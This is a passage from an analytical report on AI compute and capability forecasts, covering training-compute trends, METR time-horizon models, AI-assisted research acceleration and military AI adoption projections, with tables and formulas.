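Cheaper hardware could delay this only slightly. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the last date would move to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027, and the cost of the largest run would still rise about eightfold a year. By contrast, changing the hardware trend in Cotra's forecast moves the date by years because everything else in the forecast also grows slowly.

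Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 one model would need all the chips produced in three years, running for another three years. The supply estimate was too high, as they suspected, because they had assumed that data centres accounted for the same share of Nvidia's unit sales as of its revenue. The estimate implies 105 million chips in three years, but chip designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips in total by the end of 2025. Because the real chips were faster, their combined computing power was about half of what the estimate implied.

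The error does not affect the conclusion. If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 had worked at the speed Meta achieved with its H100s, together they would have needed about six years to complete the single training run that the trend required by then.

The third limit held developers back much less. Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in 2021, used 4,480 chips. Each copy of the model took up 280 of them, which had to exchange results as they worked. Some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further. Meta later used up to 16,000 chips for Llama 3 and still got about 40 per cent of their peak speed. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario "AI 2027", Dean (2025) infers that OpenAI had a cluster of about 100,000 H100s working together in 2024.

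The table compares three OpenAI models with the trend. Dean's comparisons imply the compute figure for GPT-4. Lohn and Musser give the trend value for GPT-3, and the other two values extend the trend from the end of 2021.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | FLOP on the 3.4-month trend | Trend divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 80 |
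| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10³⁰ | 9,000 |

As Lohn and Musser suspected, the trend had already broken when they wrote. A few months later, Epoch AI reported evidence that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published it in 2018. The first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, about three years after the trend would have reached that level.

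Lohn and Musser's estimate for GPT-4 was closer. They defined it as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 and calculated that it would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about $200 million. The real GPT-4 probably used about half as much compute and cost around $100 million, by Dean's account. OpenAI trained it in mid-2022, months after Lohn and Musser suggested that the company was turning from larger models to adapting GPT-3.

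### Compute growth slowed, but progress continued

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, less than half the rate OpenAI found. Compute grew even more slowly between individual OpenAI models, at about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Lohn and Musser expected developers to respond by relying more on better algorithms and hardware, and on models built for particular tasks. They advised governments to develop and attract skilled researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on compute.

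Progress does not seem to have slowed to match. The leading score on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, put the score at 161 in mid-2026, up from about 152 at the end of 2025, and still rising at 15 points a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the length of tasks that models can complete began growing faster around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation before answering, which measures of training compute do not include.

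Better algorithms also made up for part of the slowdown. Lohn and Musser report that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.7-fold a year. Physical compute grew 11.5-fold a year in the earlier period, so effective compute grew about 20-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold since. That is a drop from 4.3 doublings a year to 3.4, or only about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the algorithmic figure for the earlier period comes from image recognition and the later one from frontier models.

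Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend would break but gave too little weight to the growth that would follow. Fivefold growth is still very fast, and the companies that could afford it increased their lead. Lohn and Musser did write that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly, but their advice about talent depended on a sharper slowdown than the one that occurred.

Lohn's 2023 follow-up for CSET contains the projection described earlier of how spending affects the share of programs that pass their tests. In that projection, raising the budget by a factor of 100,000, from $10 million to $1 trillion, cuts failures by a factor of 3.5, from 35 to 10 per cent.

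Lohn also saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening demand for larger models. Compute for the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly, and people downloading public models preferred medium-sized ones even when the same provider offered larger ones free. Slower compute growth between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra gives some support to the first observation. But CSET acknowledges in its summary that small improvements may "unlock" valuable abilities and so justify the expense, and developers have acted as if they believe this. Downloads are also a weak measure of demand for large models, because few people own hardware that can run one.

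### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate programming and then AI research during 2027. Dean's hardware forecast for the scenario has the world's stock of AI chips growing from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He got this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold annual gain in chip efficiency for a given area of silicon by a 1.65-fold annual increase in the area produced.

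Dean based the second rate on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which he expected to limit production. He assumed manufacturers would double their capacity for both each year, then reduced the figure because newer designs are harder to make. He expected logic wafers to become the limit only after 2027, when growth in chip production would fall to about 1.25-fold a year.

The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimates and other figures for 2025 and 2026. The first power figure in the last column comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that builds on Dean's.

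| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Growth of the world stock | 2.25-fold a year | 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
| Growth of the leading company's compute | 3.4-fold a year | about 4-fold a year for OpenAI through 2025 |
| Power capacity of AI data centres, 2025 | 15 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 |
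| Power per H100 equivalent, 2025 | 0.75 kilowatts | nearly 1.6 kilowatts at New Carlisle |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion |
| Largest training run finished by September 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

Dean's forecast for the number of chips was close but slightly too low. He also identified the right bottlenecks. TSMC's packaging capacity has roughly doubled each year, as he assumed, and memory became the scarcest component in 2025.

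Dean underestimated the money and power needed to build and run the chips. He expected an H100 equivalent to cost $25,000 in 2025, including the data centre, but Amazon paid about $50,000 at New Carlisle. He also assumed that each would draw about 0.62 kilowatts, while the rate at New Carlisle is about 1.6 kilowatts. Definitions of AI data centre capacity vary, but dividing 30 gigawatts by 18 to 20 million H100 equivalents gives a similar rate. The power error matters more for the coming year, when Dean's 100 million H100 equivalents would draw 62 gigawatts on his assumptions but 160 gigawatts at New Carlisle's rate, though newer chips should reduce the higher figure.

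Companies made up the difference by spending more. Dean expected the leading developer's computing costs to rise from $16 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. At 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, that would power 3.1 to 3.8 million H100 equivalents, a little below the 4 million Dean expected the leader to average during the year.

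The largest error concerns how companies use their chips. Dean assumed that the leading developer would put about 40 per cent of its compute into training runs. His table lists a run of 10²⁷ FLOP ending in May 2025 and one four times as large ending in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra used roughly as much training compute as the first run, but about 16 months later than he forecast. This was less than a tenth of the 10²⁸ FLOP that Dean expected the leader to have available in 2025 alone.

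Some training runs may be secret, and outsiders can only estimate the size of most others. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) guessed that nobody had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but stressed how uncertain this was. Serving customers, running experiments and training smaller models presumably took up more of companies' compute than Dean expected. Dean had called his section on chip production an informed forecast and his section on companies' use of compute a best guess, and the first was more accurate.

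Capabilities also arrived later than in the scenario. In February 2026 AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that models would solve 85 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

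A shortage of chips cannot easily explain this delay. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, and most of these were on schedule. When the AI Futures Project counted every prediction equally, progress averaged 75 per cent of the predicted pace. The figure fell to between 58 and 66 per cent when each category counted equally, which gave less weight to compute. The project attributes most of its uncertainty about dates to uncertainty about how capable an AI system can be with a given amount of compute.

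A second grading in 2026 put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, according to AI Futures Project. Part of the improvement may be because this grading left out some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025.

Future hardware growth still affects the project's dates. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and research staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines. Dean thinks something similar would happen after 2027.

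### Does compute measure the right thing?

All three forecasts treat the amount of computation as a guide to what AI can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputed Cotra's forecast, arguing that the brain's computation is weak evidence of how much a machine needs. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's result depended largely on the assumption that chips would keep improving, and that the model's many other details made it look better supported than it was.

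Astral Codex Ten replies that no such new approach had appeared by early 2026 and that performance had mostly continued to follow scaling laws. A model built in 2020 gives dates close to what many forecasters now expect once two of its growth rates are corrected. Yudkowsky's practical conclusion, that the date should be earlier, was nevertheless right. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Nostalgebraist had also pointed out how little evidence supported the figure for algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the model's main weakness.

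Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method on narrower grounds. Training one enormous model is a crude way to build transformative AI, so the year in which it becomes affordable gives a rough latest date. Nothing since 2020 contradicts Cotra's forecast as an estimate of that date. The forecast was much less useful for the earliest date, because it gave only an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research traced this overconfidence to Cotra's use of single values, rather than ranges, for the growth of algorithms and hardware.

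A deeper problem is that the theory of effective compute is hard to refute. The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the test researchers choose, and anything physical compute doesn't explain can count as algorithmic progress. AI Futures Project itself writes that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

The project now bases its forecasts on developers' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, in addition to the length of tasks that models can complete. The three methods give similar dates for the automation of coding. But all of them feed into the same model of effective compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

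The best reply to the objection is that errors in estimating the required compute matter less when effective compute grows quickly. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, the true date is nearly eight years later than forecast at the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. At the measured 10.7-fold growth, it is only three years later. If limits on chips, power or money slow that growth, uncertainty about what a given amount of compute can achieve will again make the date uncertain by many years.

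## A model of how slower computing growth would delay AI agents

Cotra's forecast depended on a guess about how much compute transformative AI requires. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) avoids that guess by starting from a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and calculating how much that trend would slow if compute grew more slowly. In the paper's model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. By November 2026 task length was growing about twice as fast as in the data the paper used, but the public figures show no comparable acceleration in compute.

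### METR's time horizon

The paper measures task length with the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

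chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 per cent. If k is 1, this is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

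The tasks are self-contained, and software can score the answers. The human completion times come from people new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. METR (2026) found the same doubling time, 196 days, after adding longer tasks and re-estimating the models released since 2023.

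### Why horizon growth follows compute growth

In the paper's theory, an AI model's horizon Y depends on its effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates for years. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, which means that Y is proportional to (A × C)ᵞ. If g stands for the number of doublings a year, then:

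g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

Efficiency improves because researchers run experiments, which use experimental compute E. The paper takes its equation for this from economists' models of invention:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵠ

The exponent φ, which the paper writes as λ, measures how much extra experiments help. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to Eᵠ/Aᵝ. If experimental compute grows quickly, this ratio rises and efficiency speeds up until Aᵝ grows as fast as Eᵠ. From then on:

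g(A) = (φ/β) × g(E)

The adjustment takes months rather than years at recent growth rates. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the two results combine into:

g(Y) = γ × (1 + φ/β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for φ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the horizon doubles 0.885 times for every doubling of compute. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, so the horizon doubles 1.77 times a year, or once every 6.8 months, which is close to the observed seven months.

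If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, it doubles once a year instead of twice, and the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from one hour to one month, which is 7.4 doublings if a month is 167 working hours.

| Yearly growth of compute | Horizon doubles every | One-hour to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 4.3 years |
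| 2.6-fold (the world's stock in the year to mid-2026) | 10 months | 6.2 years |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 8.6 years |
| 1.7-fold (Dean's assumptions for after 2027) | 18 months | 11.3 years |

The 2.6-fold row matters because, as Epoch AI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot outgrow the world's total indefinitely.

### The forecast to 2033

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research and training compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended it to 2030 with the company's projections, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and kept growth constant after that. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

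| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50 per cent success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50 per cent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 per cent success | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after compute growth slows. Going from one week to one month takes about two doublings and adds two years of delay, so each doubling takes about a year longer than it did before the slowdown. The 80 per cent horizon starts out shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, so even more of its growth comes after the slowdown.

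The calculation leaves out human labour. An appendix adds it, based on estimates that labour counts twice as much as compute in algorithmic research and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would take nearly 13 months to double. The main model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute, so its forecast would be wrong if one occurred.

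### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the power law holds, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. The slope should also be the same for different families of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested these predictions on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes.

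They had 30 data points, most of them horizons inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The researchers measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. Their fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope for all the points explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²).

The line flattened for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little text for their size. The researchers used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to calculate the minimum compute needed to reach the same loss, then replotted the results, which raised the R² to 0.949. At the estimated slope of 0.454, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

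This supports the link between training compute and horizon over about four orders of magnitude, but only for two families of AI models. It doesn't test the other half of the model, which connects experiments to better algorithms. Both families date from before developers made much use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so the slope may differ for newer models.

A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. With that curve, the forecast delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two. If returns are diminishing, the main forecast is a lower bound on the delay.

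### The faster trend of 2026

The trend sped up instead of slowing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At the old rate, growth from one hour in March 2025 would have brought horizons to about seven hours by then.

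From 27 hours, one-month tasks are only 2.6 doublings away.

| Horizon doubles every | Assumption | One-month tasks at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | The November 2026 trend continues | September 2027 |
| 7 months | The old trend returns, or compute growth halves from the new trend | mid-2028 |
| 14 months | The old trend with half the compute growth | end of 2029 |
| 18 months | The old trend with 1.7-fold compute growth | late 2030 |

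All four dates are earlier than the paper's 2033. The model's proportional rule could still hold, but its starting point is out of date.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if METR's human testers are consistently faster or slower than typical experts, horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate.

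The gap between these tasks and ordinary work is much larger. Naam (2026) compared the two in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, extrapolations of METR's measure were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. The horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A model with a one-month horizon on METR's measure may therefore be unable to do a month of a researcher's job.

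### Compute or better training?

If fourfold annual growth in compute gave a seven-month doubling time, compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year for the model to produce a 3.6-month doubling time by itself. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. If each dollar bought 30 per cent more computing power every year, its compute grew roughly 5.5-fold a year. Companies can also move chips from serving customers to research, but if research already uses half of them, this can at most double its share. Total compute therefore did not accelerate nearly enough, although the amount each company spends on experiments is mostly secret.

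New training methods explain more of the change. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of AI ability, mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. On another test, WeirdML V2, which doesn't let models use outside tools, Epoch AI found no clear acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

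METR's newer tasks show a similar difference. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The best recent models had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

Reinforcement learning can also produce a temporary surge in the most useful kind of compute. A developer that starts by using 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that share to 10 per cent in one year and 100 per cent in the next. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. If this surge caused much of the acceleration, the doubling time should lengthen again even without a chip shortage.

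### How much compute new methods need

The forecast also assumes that researchers need more and more compute to find better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined a related question by cataloguing 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how much computation the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was, then assessed which innovations would have been possible under various limits.

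A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have excluded only about half of the innovations. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight older chips. One H100, running at the speed Meta achieved in training, could repeat them in 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computation because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips for testing. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, was tested on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

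These results are evidence against the idea that a chip shortage stops algorithmic progress, and Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. But the results are more consistent with the model than this suggests. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than the price of computing fell. If that continued, the median requirement would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, enough to occupy 1,000 H100s for a month. A fixed limit on computation that excludes half of past innovations would then exclude a larger share of future ones.

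The requirement may be rising partly because researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments. Barnett notes that they would probably economise under a real limit, which would make it less damaging than his figures suggest. But he counts only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale and all the secret work of closed laboratories. He also gives every innovation equal weight, although the Transformer mattered far more than most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer's advantage over an older design grows with scale, so a laboratory limited to eight H100s could have invented it without getting most of the benefit.

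### Can AI researchers replace compute?

AI systems now do part of AI research, and METR spent 11 weeks studying the effect at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

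The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos, and that the faster trend appears only when unreleased models are included.

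Earlier AI models seem to have contributed little to that jump. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances behind Mythos and reported that they had no significant help from earlier models. Anthropic probably also used more training compute.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how METR divided the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

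software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

With research compute fixed, doubling the pace requires about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice as much labour is enough. METR (2026) had guessed the same 3.5 figure in a July note on Anthropic's researchers. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because they can test more ideas. On this view, 44 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI labour (55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent) and 36 per cent from research compute.

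The split depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips for research. Tadepalli assumes that their cost does not rise as the company uses more, but concedes that this is probably false. In 2026 Anthropic was limiting its customers' usage and renting compute from a competitor, so extra research compute must have been expensive. The 44 per cent figure is therefore too low, although AI's share would reach 80 per cent only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.

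Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain would double the pace of progress without any extra compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain equivalent to everyone working four times as fast very unlikely. People can write much more code without learning four times as much from their experiments, so the poll doesn't establish how much AI speeds up research.

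The formula also implies that a laboratory that lost half its research compute would need about 1.8 times as much labour to keep its pace, which AI could plausibly supply. But the formula lets labour replace compute without limit, which becomes less realistic as experiments get scarcer. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", which suggests that AI has made experiments more valuable rather than less necessary.

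Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. In this model, AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI workers, research output cannot exceed the following multiple of what people produce alone:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The number σ measures how well work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. At that value, output is limited to about six times the human level if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths. Reaching the limit requires many AI workers, and a fixed number of chips can run more of them only if each needs less computation.

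Lasting acceleration therefore needs both abilities and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, when at least one is needed. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty.

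Tadepalli's 49 per cent counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the chips they need for training and testing, so it doesn't estimate whether AI labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. Including the chips for training and testing in Tadepalli's estimate would lower the odds of acceleration without more hardware, unless AI researchers also learned to get more from each experiment.

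## Forecasts of military adoption and the hardware they assume

Civilian forecasters such as Cotra and Dean ask when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Military planners also need to know when armed forces will have hardware that can run those systems, and when they will change their methods to use it. Four American and NATO documents from 2018 to 2026 forecast rapid adoption, but none ties its forecast to a particular rate of progress in processors. Their general assumption that hardware will improve is justified, but the evidence is weaker that armed forces will buy it, fit it into their equipment and reorganise around it.

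### Four projections

In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018), Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, estimated how far 39 technologies would advance. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report in 2021. Two of the report's chapters, *Foundations of Future Defense* and *AI and Warfare*, set out plans for the armed forces. NATO published *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* in April 2025. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which orders the American armed forces to become "AI-first".

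| Forecast | Assumption about processors | Projected adoption |
|---|---|---|
| O'Hanlon, 2018 | Rapid progress, even if it is slower than before | Many countries able to attack with robot swarms by 2040 |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Approved cloud companies can supply the computing | Foundations for widespread use in place by 2025 |
| NATO, 2025 | Private companies will lead, if they have enough data, energy and scarce metals | Better command and a constant picture of the battlefield by 2045 |
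| Department of War, 2026 | Private investment will help supply data centres and field equipment | New models in use within 30 days of release, and AI for three million staff |

O'Hanlon grades progress as moderate, high or revolutionary. Moderate progress improves performance by at most a few tens of per cent in 20 years, and high progress by perhaps 50 to 100 per cent. Revolutionary progress lets forces do things they could not attempt before. He writes that Moore's Law, by which computing capacity doubles every 18 to 24 months, "may or may not hold". He expects rapid progress either way, partly because people have yet to exploit much of the existing computing power.

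The grades are hard to check because they include no number of weapons and no date before 2040. But O'Hanlon made a similar forecast in 2000 and assessed it himself in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018). He had expected revolutionary progress in computer hardware and software, and he kept that grade for both. The number of transistors on a chip rose from about 10 million in 2000 to more than a billion in 2015, doubling at least every 27 months.

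However, O'Hanlon changed all eight of his forecasts of high progress, because seven of those technologies had made only moderate progress and progress in robotics had been revolutionary. He was right about processors, but he had looked at technologies one at a time and underestimated how much small processors would do for drones, their most important military use. The wars after 2001 also gave American forces urgent reasons to use drones, and by 2018 those forces had some 20,000 uncrewed vehicles.

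NSCAI set deadlines more than it made predictions. It warned in its *Final Report Executive Summary* that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. Its one quantitative projection relates adoption up to 2030 to the Pentagon's annual research spending on core AI technologies, comparing $1.5 billion with $8 billion. It cautioned that the spending data had large margins of error. Spending figures also depend on what counts as AI. O'Hanlon cites $7.4 billion for 2017, which includes big data and quantum computing.

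Later events suggest a weaker link between research spending and adoption. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot platform, spread quickly because companies had already paid to develop the models. It launched in December 2025, roughly meeting the commission's deadline for unclassified chatbots, but the secret networks were still short of chips in 2026.

According to NATO's chapter on AI and quantum technology, further progress depends on large amounts of data and energy, and on access to scarce elements such as gallium and germanium. The chapter gives no growth rate for processors. The report's timelines come from survey responses, so they include whatever each respondent assumed about hardware. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* objects that the report treats technology as an outside force, when institutions and technology shape each other. This is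 partly unfair, since the report describes strategic competition as a driver of technology. The objection is stronger on adoption, where the report lists likely military benefits without estimating how long armed forces will take to obtain them.

The January 2026 strategy is the most specific of the four. It starts seven projects, each with a first demonstration due within six months, and makes the 30-day rule a main criterion for buying models. In its paragraph on compute, the Department of War promises "substantial resources" but gives no amount of money, chips or electricity. It plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing, and on a computing platform for government science.

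### How Epoch AI's data reached defence analysts

Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) brought civilian trend lines into the defence debate. Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons. He wanted to help officials design rules and export controls that would still work as computing got cheaper.

His inputs came mainly from Epoch AI. Training compute for the largest models was doubling every 7 months, and the price-performance of AI chips every 2.1 years, or 25.2 months. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the growth in cost, in doublings a month:

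1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 1/9.7

The cost of the largest training run was doubling every 9.7 months. Scharre extended the trends from GPT-4, whose training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost an estimated $50 million.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 8.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 2036 | $8 trillion | 3.5 × 10³² |

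Scharre did not expect the projections in the last rows to come true, because by the late 2020s costs would exceed what companies could pay. He also calculated a version with slower cost growth, in which the doubling time lengthens by a month and a half every year.

The slower version has been more accurate. Starting from GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in mid-2022, the simple trend gives a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run by then, used about a third of that. The slower version gives about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a third more than GPT-6 Astra used.

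These projections are not independent of the civilian ones. Scharre builds on work by Cotra, by Lohn and Musser, and by Epoch AI, and Open Philanthropy commissioned Cotra's forecast and helped fund Scharre's. When defence analysts and civilian forecasters agree about compute growth, they are partly relying on the same data, so an error in that data would affect both sets of forecasts.

The projection is also limited to how much compute a well-funded company could use to train one model. Military planners need to know how many chips an armed force can install on its own networks and vehicles, and the January 2026 strategy cites no estimate of that.

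### The argument the forecasts share

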